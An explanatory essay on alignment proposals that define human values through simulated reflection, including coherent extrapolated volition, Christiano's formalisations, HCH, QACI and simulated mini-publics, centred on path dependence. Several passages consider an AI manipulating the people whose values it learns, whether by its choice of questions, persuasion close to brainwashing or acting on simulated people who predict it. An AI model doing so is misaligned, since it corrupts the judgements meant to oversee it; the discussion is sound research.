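# Simulating people to find their considered values: how the philosopher, the framing and the simulation affect the answer

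## A person whose values depend on whom they hear first

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people want. What someone says or chooses today is a poor guide to what they want if they lack information or are conflicted, so much of the field's work aims instead at the person's *considered values*, meaning what they would value after reflection under good conditions. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an example. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows that giving the same money to a malaria charity could be expected to save several lives. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would want to give the money away, so the donation is closer to his considered values than the piano is.

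An *idealisation procedure* is a specified way of getting from a person as they are to their considered values. It sets how much information and time they get, which arguments they hear and who is with them. Some proposals would run the procedure on a *simulated person*, a computation meant to react as a particular human would, and take its settled reactions as the answer. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) offered an early precise goal of this kind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be) is based on a related idea. But the answer may depend on details nobody meant to matter, such as who speaks first.

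### Two philosophers and a hundredth birthday

*Humans are not agents*, posted on the forum LessWrong by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong on 9 June 2017, illustrates the problem with an imagined person who does not want to live past a hundred. Every year, however, this person wants to live to the next one, and predictably always will. Repeated year after year, the short-term wish amounts to a wish to live for ever. The two wishes conflict, so there has to be some way to choose between them.

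A natural way to settle such a conflict is with a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences. A smoker who wishes they did not want cigarettes has one. Someone who firmly believed that their long-term wishes should override their short-term ones would have a meta-preference that settled the matter of the hundredth birthday. Armstrong worries that on questions like this people often have only a half-formed meta-preference, or none, and that the way somebody asks can push them in either direction.

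Armstrong therefore adds a scheduler, who must send the person to one of two philosophers. Professor R. T. Long recommends following long-term preferences, and Paul Kurtz recommends following short-term ones. Whichever philosopher the person meets will persuade them, and nobody they meet afterwards will change their mind, so the scheduler's choice determines the person's meta-preference. Armstrong asks what the scheduler ought to do and on what principle. The scheduler can't just do what the person wants, because the person won't have a meta-preference that could settle the choice until after the appointment.

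The scheduler can't stay neutral either, because one of the philosophers has to come first. An AI that assists someone while learning their preferences would face this choice repeatedly, and its incentives when making it are a separate topic. Replying to a reader under the post, Armstrong wrote that one can successfully model the person as having a mix of preferences, conditional on which philosopher they meet first. That description may be accurate, but the AI can't decide what to do from it alone.

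The example is an extreme case of *path dependence*, which means that the end point of reflection depends on the route taken, even when every route covers the same material. Carlsmith gives a more everyday example. Someone gets to know Suzy, a newly qualified doctor who likes Stoic philosophy and cryptocurrency, then follows her to Delaware, takes up Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If they had met someone else, they would have ended up with different values. The opposite is *convergence*, where different routes lead to the same or nearly the same values, as when two friends read quite different books about farming and both give up meat.

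Armstrong stipulates that the first conversation's effect is permanent, and offers no evidence that people work this way. The scheduler's power depends mostly on that permanence. If Kurtz could undo next week what Long did this week, the scheduler would only have the power to decide who speaks last, or no power at all. But milder versions are plausible. *Conditional meta-preferences*, a short note also by Armstrong, observes that many people would want to hold a philosophical position if someone gave them a very convincing argument for it. When the first philosopher persuades such a person, nothing has gone wrong by the person's own standards, because they wanted to follow good arguments and followed the one they heard.

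### Whether there is a conflict to settle

Several readers of the post denied that the person contradicts themselves. One pointed out that wanting another year and not wanting to live past a hundred are compatible today. They conflict only at ninety-nine, and only because the person's preferences have changed by then. Another read "I don't want to live past 100" as shorthand for "not if I'll be sick and feeble", in which case better facts about old age would resolve the conflict without a philosopher's help. A third replied with anecdotes of healthy, clever, happy eighty-year-olds who say they have lived about long enough. The second reader has a point about many everyday conflicts, which any decent idealisation procedure would resolve by supplying the facts, but the hard cases are the conflicts that remain when the person has all the facts.

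Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, wrote down a conflict of that kind. An agent gets two sorts of reward at each turn, a long-term sort $R^l$ and a short-term sort $R^s$, and at turn $t$ it tries to maximise

$$R_t=\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\left(\gamma_l^{\tau}R^l_{t+\tau}+\gamma_s^{\tau}R^s_{t+\tau}\right),\qquad 0<\gamma_s<\gamma_l\le 1.$$

The two constants $\gamma$ are discount rates, which set how quickly a reward counts for less as it gets further away in time. Because $\gamma_s$ is the smaller, food or drugs hardly count when they are far off but count a great deal when they are near. If there were only one discount rate, moving forward a turn would rescale the whole sum without changing any decision. With two, the agent makes long-term plans but drops them when it meets a temptation on the way.

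Armstrong suggests three ways to repair such an agent, though he calls none of them ideal. The first is to freeze today's version of the formula permanently. If, for illustration, $\gamma_l$ is 0.99 and $\gamma_s$ is 0.5, a short-term reward ten turns ahead then carries about a thousandth of the weight of a long-term one, so freezing the formula nearly eliminates one of the agent's two sources of reward. The second is to set the two rates equal, but short-term pleasures then count heavily in plans for the distant future. The third is to look at how the agent typically lives and design a consistent reward that reproduces roughly the same mix of short-term and long-term rewards. How much indulgence to keep would depend on whether the person regards their indulgences as sins or as quirks.

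Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's model, thought that freezing was correct by definition, because an agent that designs a successor now will design it to pursue what the agent wants now. That seems right for an agent building a successor, but less convincing as a way to find out what a person values over a life. In the case of the hundredth birthday, freezing decides in Professor Long's favor, and anyone who thinks the ninety-nine-year-old deserves a say will want an argument for that. A philosopher could likewise sway someone on whether to regard an indulgence as a sin or a quirk.

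In the classic account of how a thoughtful person resolves such tensions, they adjust their particular judgements and general principles until these fit together, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. Carlsmith's Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He cannot keep all three beliefs, and he would give up the last. Someone else who started with the same beliefs might give up the second and stop buying suits, and their views would fit together just as well. Carlsmith asks how much weight simplicity should get against intuition in this process, and he doubts that anyone can justify a particular weighting without appealing to the attitudes of the person doing it. So a person could reach one equilibrium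 after an afternoon with Long and another after an afternoon with Kurtz, without making a logical error in either case.

### Showing the person both outcomes

A commenter on the original post asked, as a "naive question", whether the person in the example could resolve the problem themselves. When the commenter notices an inconsistency in their own values, they find themselves making a further moral judgement to try to resolve it. They suggested showing the person, or a suitably accurate simulation of them, that their preference depends on which philosopher they meet. Where order matters, the person could also see several orders, or even their simulated selves' reactions to every possible order. They might then form a new judgement, and perhaps that is the one to count as morally relevant.

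The same reader listed the method's reliance on simulation as a weakness, and did not know how to get the same effect without it. They also did not think the solution was close to fully general, and suspected it would do little to resolve Armstrong's puzzlement or their own.

The first objection from others was that most people have few higher-order preferences, perhaps two levels at most. This did not match the proposer's own introspection. The objector's side replied that when two of a person's convictions collide, such as a belief that markets solve everything and a belief in global warming, and the person can't ignore the tension or explain it away, they often go by feeling and by their social circle far more than by any principle. Another commenter objected that you can keep asking a person "why?" for dozens of layers. The objector agreed, but said the claim was about articulated meta-preferences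 that explain the preferences below them. That distinction seems right, because a long string of reasons may give the history of a preference without containing any rule for choosing between two preferences.

Some higher levels do exist in ordinary life. Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* retells the joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when offered apple or blueberry, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Most people would rather not decide like that, so they have a meta-preference that options they don't take should not affect their choice. But a guest who takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid looking greedy is letting the largest piece affect the choice, and most people would approve. Their approval is a preference about when to apply the meta-preference, which puts it on a third level.

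The cake example shows that people can produce such judgements when a case calls for one. The proposed solution needs little more than that, because it aims to prompt a new judgement rather than find an existing one. But a judgement made on the spot can be swayed by how the case is presented. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a response to his later work, warns that "humans often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented". The open question about this method is whether another round of judgement removes the dependence on presentation or only moves it up a level.

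### Why simulate instead of asking

A real person can meet only one philosopher first. If that meeting changes them permanently, no later interview can show what effect meeting the other philosopher first would have had. Someone running a simulation can start it twice from the same saved state, once with Long and once with Kurtz, and compare the results. The proposed way out depends on repeatable trials like this.

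A simulated person can also have more time and more information than a human life allows. Carlsmith considers a procedure in which ten copies of someone think for a thousand years, and no copy takes a step of reasoning that another ten would reject after a thousand years' thought about that step. (His complaint is that he can see no reason to stop at ten copies or a thousand years.)

Armstrong notes that an AI that asks people which meta-preferences they endorse can influence the answer through its choice of questions. *New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) illustrates the same worry more vividly. Almost everyone thinks a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with is harmless, and most people think brainwashing is bad, but with a sufficiently persuasive AI, such a conversation might be brainwashing. A simulation at least leaves the real person unchanged until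 somebody acts on the result. Armstrong also suggests inferring preferences from data the AI cannot influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year, but that behaviour doesn't show how the person would react to an argument they have never heard.

### The philosopher, the presentation and the simulation

When two simulated runs end in different places, the cause may be the philosopher, meaning the human or machine that presents arguments to the simulated person. To isolate this influence, one would change only the speaker and keep the starting state, question and sequence the same. Some influence is welcome, since the procedure would be pointless if arguments never moved anybody, but it is hard to tell persuasion from manipulation. Carlsmith gives one test, crediting Carl Shulman for discussion of it. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content, that counts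 against it. Armstrong's philosophers do badly on this test, because opposite pieces of advice work equally well when heard first. Carlsmith points out, though, that people grow attached to their home town in much the same way, and few would call that brainwashing.

The test also leaves some cases unresolved. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert them too, and has to decide whether their idealisation procedure should include reading it. They can predict what they would conclude after reading it, but that prediction doesn't settle whether they should trust the conclusion.

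Presentation can change the answer even when the speaker and the arguments stay the same. A *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused by different wording of the same options. For example, mince labelled "90% lean" appeals to shoppers who would hesitate over "10% fat". An *order effect* is a change in judgement caused by the sequence in which the same cases or arguments appear, as when a small flat looks roomy to someone who has just viewed a smaller one. An order effect may fade during reflection, but if it persists to the end, it is path dependence. Armstrong's example doesn't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the order, because Long prevails by coming first. To separate them, one philosopher would have to present both cases to the simulated person, in each order.

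*Fidelity* is how closely a simulation's reactions match those the real person would have in the same situation. A husband who orders for his wife shows high fidelity at their usual restaurant, but he may do no better than a stranger in a country whose food neither of them knows. Low fidelity is a defect of the simulation, whereas sensitivity to speakers, wording and order may be a real trait of the person. A perfect simulation of Armstrong's person would still side with Long on one run and Kurtz on the other, so better simulation cannot remove this kind of dependence. A bad simulation might well hide it, so if both runs end in the same verdict, the person may have steady values or the simulation may be insensitive to the arguments.

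The obvious check is to compare the simulation's answers with the living person's on questions both can answer. Even then, a mismatch is ambiguous. A simulation built from what someone said in March may disagree with them in June because it was wrong all along, or because they have changed their mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues object in *Moral Change or Noise?* that alignment methods treat moral preferences as static targets, though these preferences often change over time.

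## Proposals that define values by a simulated person's verdict

Nobody knows how to write a person's values down as a formula. One way round this is to write down a procedure for finding them, and to have the AI pursue whatever the procedure would return. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of an AI whose values are those a rational agent would hold under idealised conditions. *Indirect decision theory* turns the idea into a definition. For any possible world $w$,

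$$U(w)=\text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be after idealised reflection},$$

and the AI should take the action with the highest expected $U$. The definition is only as clear as the phrase "idealised reflection", which people have spelled out in very different ways since 2004.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Fred wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a sense Fred still wants box B, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) calls this his *volition*. Correcting one fact is enough to find his volition here. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we want to know what he would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. He would need years of education before he could answer, and versions of him whose lives had gone differently would probably write different AIs.

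Yudkowsky calls the process that takes Fred as he is and returns his volition a *dynamic*. The AI starts with a readout of Fred's brain, or an approximate model of his mind, and adds what it knows about the world, such as which box holds the diamond. It then does "something complicated" and produces an account of what Fred wants. The essay describes this step mostly by its aims. The modelled people should know more, think faster, be more like the people they wish they were, and have grown up further together.

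The kind of person someone wishes to be can overrule their firm decision. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would deepen over the years. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Fred's wish to be free of hatred works as a meta-preference, and it decides the case because he already has it.

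The proposal requires Fred to develop in the company of others because the person he would become alone in a padded cell is a poor guide to what he wants. The dynamic therefore has to model conversations as well as minds, and the AI's models of everybody else serve as the philosophers Fred hears. People's volition may exclude some influences, such as trashy television.

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust the result, and called them ad hoc. *Spread* is how unpredictable the volition is, as when someone's wish for a banana tomorrow depends on things nobody can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, they would need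 a long education before agreeing, and at long distance, they would find the volition incomprehensible.

Armstrong's person with the two philosophers would show high spread, but only if the dynamic simulated both possible first meetings. If it simulated only the one with Professor Long, it would return a settled preference and no spread. Yudkowsky saw that someone undecided about what kind of person to become may carry that uncertainty into millions of later decisions. In such cases he wanted the AI to keep options open and wait for people to decide.

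When spread and muddle grow too high, the AI must leave the question pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, so that any failure to find humanity's volition is visible and safe. That seems the right way to treat a person who has no settled answer, although someone still has to decide how much spread and muddle is too much.

The AI would also give more weight to a "no" from people's far-future selves than to a "yes". If those selves had an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons nobody now could follow, that would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill their lives with them. While revising the essay, Yudkowsky made his rules about influence optional because they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

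The design is meant to replace the programmers' initial dynamic with a better one, if the volition it finds favors one. Yudkowsky wanted to begin with humankind's volition for the same reason. A collective procedure can lead to everyone getting their own procedure, whereas separate individual procedures cannot change the rules that govern how they interact.

Different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each optimal by its own standard, or they might all lead to roughly the same one. Yudkowsky did not know which would happen, and was not worried as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. He wrote that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could change the future too. But a programmer, unlike the bird, might be able to foresee where a starting definition leads, and Yudkowsky grants in the same passage that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

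As a final safeguard, he considered a *Last Judge*, a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it with a single 1 or 0. He did not commit to having one. Any good future will contain things that horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800, and a judge might veto it for that reason.

### One brain and an unlimited computer

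Christiano's 2012 formalisation replaces the "something complicated" with mathematical objects. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it as modelling a single human brain mathematically and specifying an environment in which that brain will spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever the brain comes up with.

First, researchers collect data about a real person, such as brain scans, and the definition picks out the simplest model that explains the data. The environment centres on an idealised computer, which the simulated person uses through a terminal. A version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would be enough.

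Nobody outside sends the simulated person any arguments, so they pick their own philosophers. Christiano expected that they would soon build themselves a pleasant place to work and a community made up of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulated worlds like Earth. One reader thought this could make the system chaotic, because early choices about the environment would influence later ones. The definition doesn't capture this variation, because it specifies only one run. If some early accident leads the person to build a Professor Long before a Paul Kurtz, then the priority of long-term wishes becomes, by definition, what they value.

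The output is a single number, which the AI tries to maximize. The AI's conduct can affect the number because the simulated people have enough computing power to work out what the AI does and score it. They could, for instance, give a high score only if the AI replaces itself with a different sort of agent.

No computer could run this program, but an AI would not need to run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which is a definite number that nobody will ever count. Mathematicians can still estimate it, because the prime number theorem gives the share of primes below a large $N$ as about $1/\ln N$, which here is roughly one in $10^{30}$. An AI could similarly conclude, without centuries of simulated reflection, that almost anybody in the simulated person's position would give torture a low score. Christiano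 hoped that an AI able to follow any reasoning that humans can follow would avoid whatever humans suspect the simulated person would condemn.

A reader objected to this step with a variation on the scheme. Suppose the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and an instruction for the AI to find the data by brute-force search. The definition picks out the same verdict, and people can still see that it would probably condemn torture. But an AI that can't break the hash can't learn this from the definition, so our being able to see something doesn't guarantee that the AI can. Christiano's write-up had suggested that an AI that couldn't do the reasoning itself could borrow the models people have of one another, or simply ask. The reader doubted that this would work either, because borrowing the models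 would already require a usable model of a human, and nobody knows how to put a word like "torture" into the formal terms a question would need.

Even an AI that reasons well would be unable to predict some of the person's verdicts. It might be nearly certain of the verdict on torture and still have no idea whether the person would side with Long or with Kurtz. It would then have to act on a probability-weighted guess, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would have stopped.

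Readers also worried that the AI could influence the simulated people without touching the simulation. If they predict the AI's behaviour, they may react to what they predict, which could give the AI a way to obtain an easier goal. One suggested remedy was for the simulated people to ignore the AI completely until they knew how to take it into account safely. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described a related hazard, in which a sophisticated subject realises that others are trying to model its behaviour and shapes its output accordingly. Another reader raised the possibility that reflection would make the simulated people egoists, who might direct the AI to look after them instead of the living.

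Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, his scheme was the first to precisely specify a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He never called it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Consulting one's own considered judgment

Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* replaces the centuries with a few days at an ordinary computer. The person receives a question $Q$, as a file of up to a gigabyte, and has those days to write an answer. They may reason, write programs, run experiments or talk to a friend. They can also put any other question to a black box $J$, which answers at once. Write $R^J(Q)$ for the answer the person ends up with when they have $J$ to consult. Then $J$ reflects their considered judgment if, for every question,

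$$J(Q)=R^J(Q).$$

When the person thinks about any question for a few more days, with access to all of $J$'s other answers, they end up agreeing with $J$'s answer. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium.

Chess shows why this could be powerful. To find out whether White can win from a position, the person asks $J$ about each position White could move to. If those answers are right, the person's answer is too, and the chain of questions ends at checkmates that anyone can recognise. Someone who sees only one move ahead can therefore answer perfectly. The person can also ask $J$ which methods to use, what they have overlooked, or whether reading a certain answer would mislead them.

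Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such $J$ exists, provided its answers may be partly random, but not that there is only one. Christiano notes that a person who forgets that chess positions can repeat may end up with a loop of questions to which any answer is consistent. The same could happen with values. Suppose the person is asked whether their long-term wishes should override their short-term ones, and they put that question to $J$ and copy the reply. Then either "yes" or "no" would satisfy the equation.

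Christiano's example of a bad solution is a "virus", an answer that leads anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever they are working on. He was optimistic that people could scrutinise their reasoning closely enough to catch such failures. If they couldn't, he would restrict them to chains of questions that end. Scrutiny should help against a bad answer, but it is less clear how it would help decide between two answers that both survive it.

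The quality of the answers also depends on who is thinking. Christiano concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than their first reaction. He thinks there is a good chance that adults are past some threshold, because they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?"

To build $J$, he assumes a very good predictor, an algorithm that reads a long log of questions and answers and predicts the next entry. Given a question, it predicts what the person would write. About one time in a hundred, the person actually answers the question, with the predictor's help, and the answer goes into the log. If the predictions are perfect, $J$ satisfies the equation while the person does very little of the work.

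The scheme fails if the practice questions are random, as they were in Christiano's first version. Nearly all random files are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that makes sense. The person might also behave strangely, because someone who flips 100,000 coins and gets a question about scientific method will suspect that it isn't chance. In the corrected version, the log also records questions from earlier work, and the predictor uses them to generate similar practice questions.

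In January 2016 Christiano described a simpler relative of this scheme, called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano considered HCH the best precise specification available of a person's enlightened judgement, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Any real version would have to replace the copies with an imperfect predictor, or with a system trained to give answers that Hugh rates highly. Christiano did not know whether such a system would stay true to Hugh's judgement. A more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect what he wants.

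The only philosophers Hugh can consult are copies of himself. This keeps outsiders from swaying him, but each copy sees only the question that the previous one wrote, so an unfortunate wording near the top can cause framing effects in all the copies below. The copies also share any bias Hugh may have, such as a tendency to side with whoever speaks first.

### Asking people who live in the real world

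Christiano later moved away from the 2012 scheme. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), a report from his organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is mainly about getting an AI to reveal what it knows, but one section defines a utility function through human judgement. When a reader asked why this definition differed from the 2012 version, he gave two reasons. The first was that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about a definition as abstract as the 2012 one. The reader who brought up the cryptographic hash had made much the same point. The second, more minor concern was that the 2012 version relied on hypothetical people who were very unlike real ones and might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions.

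The new version uses questions that the AI should find easy, about what the future would be like and how ordinary people living in it would judge it. Any power-seeking AI has to predict these things anyway. The people live in the real world while their AI defends them, and they can delegate the judgement to later people, who can delegate it again. Ideally, nobody in the chain would have any reason to think "I guess I'm one of the humans responsible for figuring out the utility function". Christiano wanted to ask each person only what they would like their own future to be.

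The reader objected that a chain of delegation could end in a very improbable future, and an AI can gain power without being good at predicting improbable futures. Christiano answered that the people in the chain should closely resemble the people who will actually exist. He also conceded that people further along the chain might grow wiser and realise that something in their past had gone badly wrong. If they admit it, the AI will steer towards a different future and they will never exist, so the more selfish among them may claim to be satisfied. He had no clear answer to this, though he thought the problem was worse for many rival approaches.

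### One day, with a different file

Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual intervals* (QACI) begins with a real exchange between an AI and a user. The AI generates a large file of random text, sends it to the user and then does nothing. The user ponders the file for a day and sends back an answer. The rest of the AI starts running only after that, with a goal that refers to what the user would have answered that day if the file had been different.

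The designers can then put a real question in the imagined file, such as a request for a utility function that represents human values. The AI predicts the user's answer and uses it, word for word, as the file for another run of the same day. Each run improves on the last, and because a file can contain software, the user can work with tools built in earlier runs. The process ends when an answer opens with an agreed phrase meaning "finished", followed by formal mathematics. The AI takes that mathematics as its goal, so it never has to interpret English.

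Leake and Persson set the scheme out mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. They worked at Orthogonal, which researches this kind of alignment.

QACI avoids two of the 2012 scheme's problems. The user gave the real answer before the AI did anything, so the AI can't get a more convenient answer by manipulating the user (Leake makes an exception for exotic cases). And no simulated person is confined for centuries, because each simulation of the user lasts only a day.

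But the file is now the user's only link with earlier runs, so each run can influence the next as a philosopher would. A persuasive mistake in the third run could affect the thirtieth. One of Leake's variants offers some protection. The user can ask for fifty separate chains of runs, each starting from a different prompt, and for one further chain to read and interpret all the results, which would at least reveal any disagreement among the fifty.

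The user also faces Christiano's coin problem. On the real day the file contains noise, so a user who opens it and finds a sensible question can infer that the day is hypothetical. Leake's design depends on the user continuing to help after noticing this.

### Simulated assemblies

The designs so far assume predictors or computers that didn't exist when the designs were proposed. In *A proposal for importing society's values*, Leike (2023) aimed for something a small team could prototype with the language models of the time. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI but presented the idea as his own, not the company's. His proposal concerns what groups of people value and is modelled on the *mini-public*, a small, randomly chosen group of citizens who study an issue, debate it and reach a decision.

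The developers collect questions whose answers depend on values, such as how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion. They hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions with an AI assistant's help, and they record everything. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. The developers then train a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's background. For a new question, copies of the model, each given a different background, deliberate, and a final procedure turns their views into one decision.

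Cost is the main reason to simulate. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI developers have millions of such questions. Leike estimated that, at 2023 prices, a dollar could buy a simulation of deliberation that would take people tens of hours. He imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that would let a user object and immediately convene a simulated mini-public. The user could read the whole debate or join in, and if the mini-public disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers. He wanted real people to stay involved in important decisions.

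In this design, an AI assistant takes on much of the philosopher's role. It writes a briefing for the participants, as neutral as possible, answers their questions and moderates the discussion. Leike worried that people who know nothing about a topic may not know what to ask, and he wondered how to help them start without steering their final decision. He also wanted the simulated participants to become better informed and more thoughtful without changing their values, but noted that people's values tend to change as they learn more and think more critically.

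Under the proposal, developers would check the results by rerunning a deliberation with different participants, or with a different way of combining their views, and seeing how much the decision changed. The most relevant test, and the most expensive, would compare simulated decisions with those of real mini-publics. Changing the participants shows how much the decision depends on who takes part, but developers would also have to change the briefing to find out whether it matters.

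Leike called the proposal a concrete step towards Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but his simulated people represent what humanity values now, with no extrapolation of their moral growth. When real people change their minds, the developers record new deliberations and train again, so the system's moral progress is no faster than humanity's. This gives up most of what idealisation was meant to provide, but the simulation doesn't have to predict where a person's reflection would end.

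He also listed weaknesses. Most people would never take part, and nobody would be to blame when a decision went wrong. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) makes a more general argument of this kind. It identifies six values that democratic institutions serve, some important for their results and others for their own sake, and argues that language models cannot, even in principle, perform some of the functions those values depend on.

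Related work often keeps real people in the discussion. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a model to help people who disagree find common ground, in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Leike named their work as a first step toward what he proposes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that language models could help because existing online platforms mostly group people by their votes on short statements and can miss the reasons they give.

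Others have suggested asking a language model about one individual. *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do* proposes giving the model roughly the instruction in its title. A commenter described this as reinventing coherent extrapolated volition for a single person. Another discussion there raised a problem with using a model trained only to predict text. Nobody knows how to build a fusion power plant, so blueprints for one on today's internet are fictional or wrong, and a model that predicts text well will produce fictional blueprints. The same problem applies to values, because nobody has written down what they would value after a thousand years of reflection.

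### Does this only hand the problem to someone else?

When Christiano shared the 2012 scheme on LessWrong, Mitchell Porter objected that it left all the hard work to imaginary people. He compared it to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to solving the problem. He thought the plan, written as code, amounted to one function that makes a causal model of a researcher and another that asks the model to solve the problem, with every difficulty hidden inside these two functions. He also expected non-human AI to exist before anyone could emulate a whole brain.

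Others replied that nobody had to emulate a person first. The definition could be given directly to a self-improving AI that started on weak hardware, since the AI would only have to estimate the verdict. One commenter thought that a purely mathematical AI might soon be able to model a person if it were given a long string of digits the person had produced and asked for the program most likely to have generated it. The commenter admitted that separating the person from the rest of the world would be difficult. They would gladly switch to solving the problem directly, but so far saw a workable approach only to the indirect version. Christiano argued in defence of the proposal that people facing a catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

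These replies answer the complaint about hardware fairly well. They do less to answer Porter's other complaint, that nobody has said how to extrapolate a person's values. A precise definition that refers to a person's eventual conclusions is only as good as those conclusions, and it gives no way to tell good conclusions from bad ones.

Porter's alternative was to work out how people make decisions, idealise that procedure by its own criteria, and build the result into an AI. He thought this would be like making an AI friendly to the roundworm *C. elegans*, only much harder. But the idealising step raises the problem of the two philosophers again, because if someone has no criterion for ranking long-term wishes against short-term ones, their decision procedure has no standard of its own to apply.

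June Ku's MetaEthical AI assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult brains in it. For each brain, the AI looks for a decision algorithm that has the same structure as the brain's causal processes, compresses the brain's behaviour well, and interprets the person charitably. The AI then works out what the person's beliefs and desires are about. It starts with sense data that refer to themselves and builds up from there through logical and causal combinations.

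The next step is to find the person's higher-order decisions, which are about what to value or how to decide. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* defines a brain's *rational utility function* as the one its decision algorithm would arrive at if it decided better and avoided unrelated distortions of value. This method does not ask a simulated person for a verdict. Ku argues that simulating a whole person brings in all their biases along with their reasoning, that the strange circumstances might also damage or change the person, and that safeguards added afterwards would only patch bad input.

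One reader doubted that people's fundamental norms determine their moral views, because their surroundings, especially the status games they play, seem to matter so much. Some of those games make people want to lock in their views so that further reflection can't change them. Ku answered that the method avoids such distortions and follows only paths of correct reasoning. This is a fair reply about bias, but it doesn't help when two correct paths reach different conclusions, as in Carlsmith's example of Giovanni, the suits and the drowning children. Another reader asked how to measure which influences are "unrelated" and how much they distort. For someone Long would persuade, the method's result depends heavily on whether Long's argument counts as reasoning or as a distortion.

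Another objection was to the idea that values can be read from a brain at all. Two thermostats can contain identical springs while one controls a heater and the other an air conditioner, so the spring alone is not enough to tell what the thermostat is for. In Ku's view, a mind, unlike a spring, can refer to the outside world by reasoning about what causes its sensations.

### The designs compared

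MetaEthical AI has no simulated person who hears arguments, so its entries in the middle columns give the nearest equivalent.

| Design | What is simulated | What the simulated person is given | Who chooses that input | What counts as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (2004) | Humankind, including how people influence one another | More knowledge, faster thought, growth towards who they wish to be, and company | The AI, following a dynamic that the programmers write and people's volition may replace | The wishes on which the extrapolated people agree |
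| Formalisation of indirect normativity (2012) | One brain | An unlimited computer and unlimited time | The designers set up the environment, and the simulated person does the rest | A number that the AI tries to maximise |
| Considered judgment and HCH | One person answering a question, and copies of them answering others | A question, plus instant answers to any further questions | Whoever asks the opening question, then the person and their copies | The written answer |
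| ELK version | People living in possible real futures | Ordinary life under an AI's protection | Events, the people themselves and the AI that defends them | Their judgement of the future they live in |
| QACI | One user's day, many times over | A text file | The designers write the first file, and the simulated user writes the later ones | Formal mathematics that follows an agreed phrase |
| Simulated deliberation (2023) | A group of people with written backgrounds | A question, a briefing, an AI assistant and one another's arguments | The developers and the AI assistant | A compromise or the result of a vote |
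| MetaEthical AI | A decision algorithm inferred from a brain | No arguments, only better decisions about what to value | The algorithm's own higher-order standards | The rational utility function |

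## Arguments for and against expecting one answer

Most of these designs work well only if a person would reach roughly the same conclusions however their reflection proceeded. Philosophers debated a similar assumption long before anyone proposed simulating a person. They mainly wanted to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it, and one of their leading theories also appeals to a version of that person who is better placed to judge.

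### What a fully informed person would want

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with easy cases. When thirsty, he would stop wanting the liquid in a glass if he learned that it was poison. He would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. And he would be less tempted to leave philosophy for a job as a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn less than philosophers. In each case the later desire seems better than the earlier one, apparently because of the extra information.

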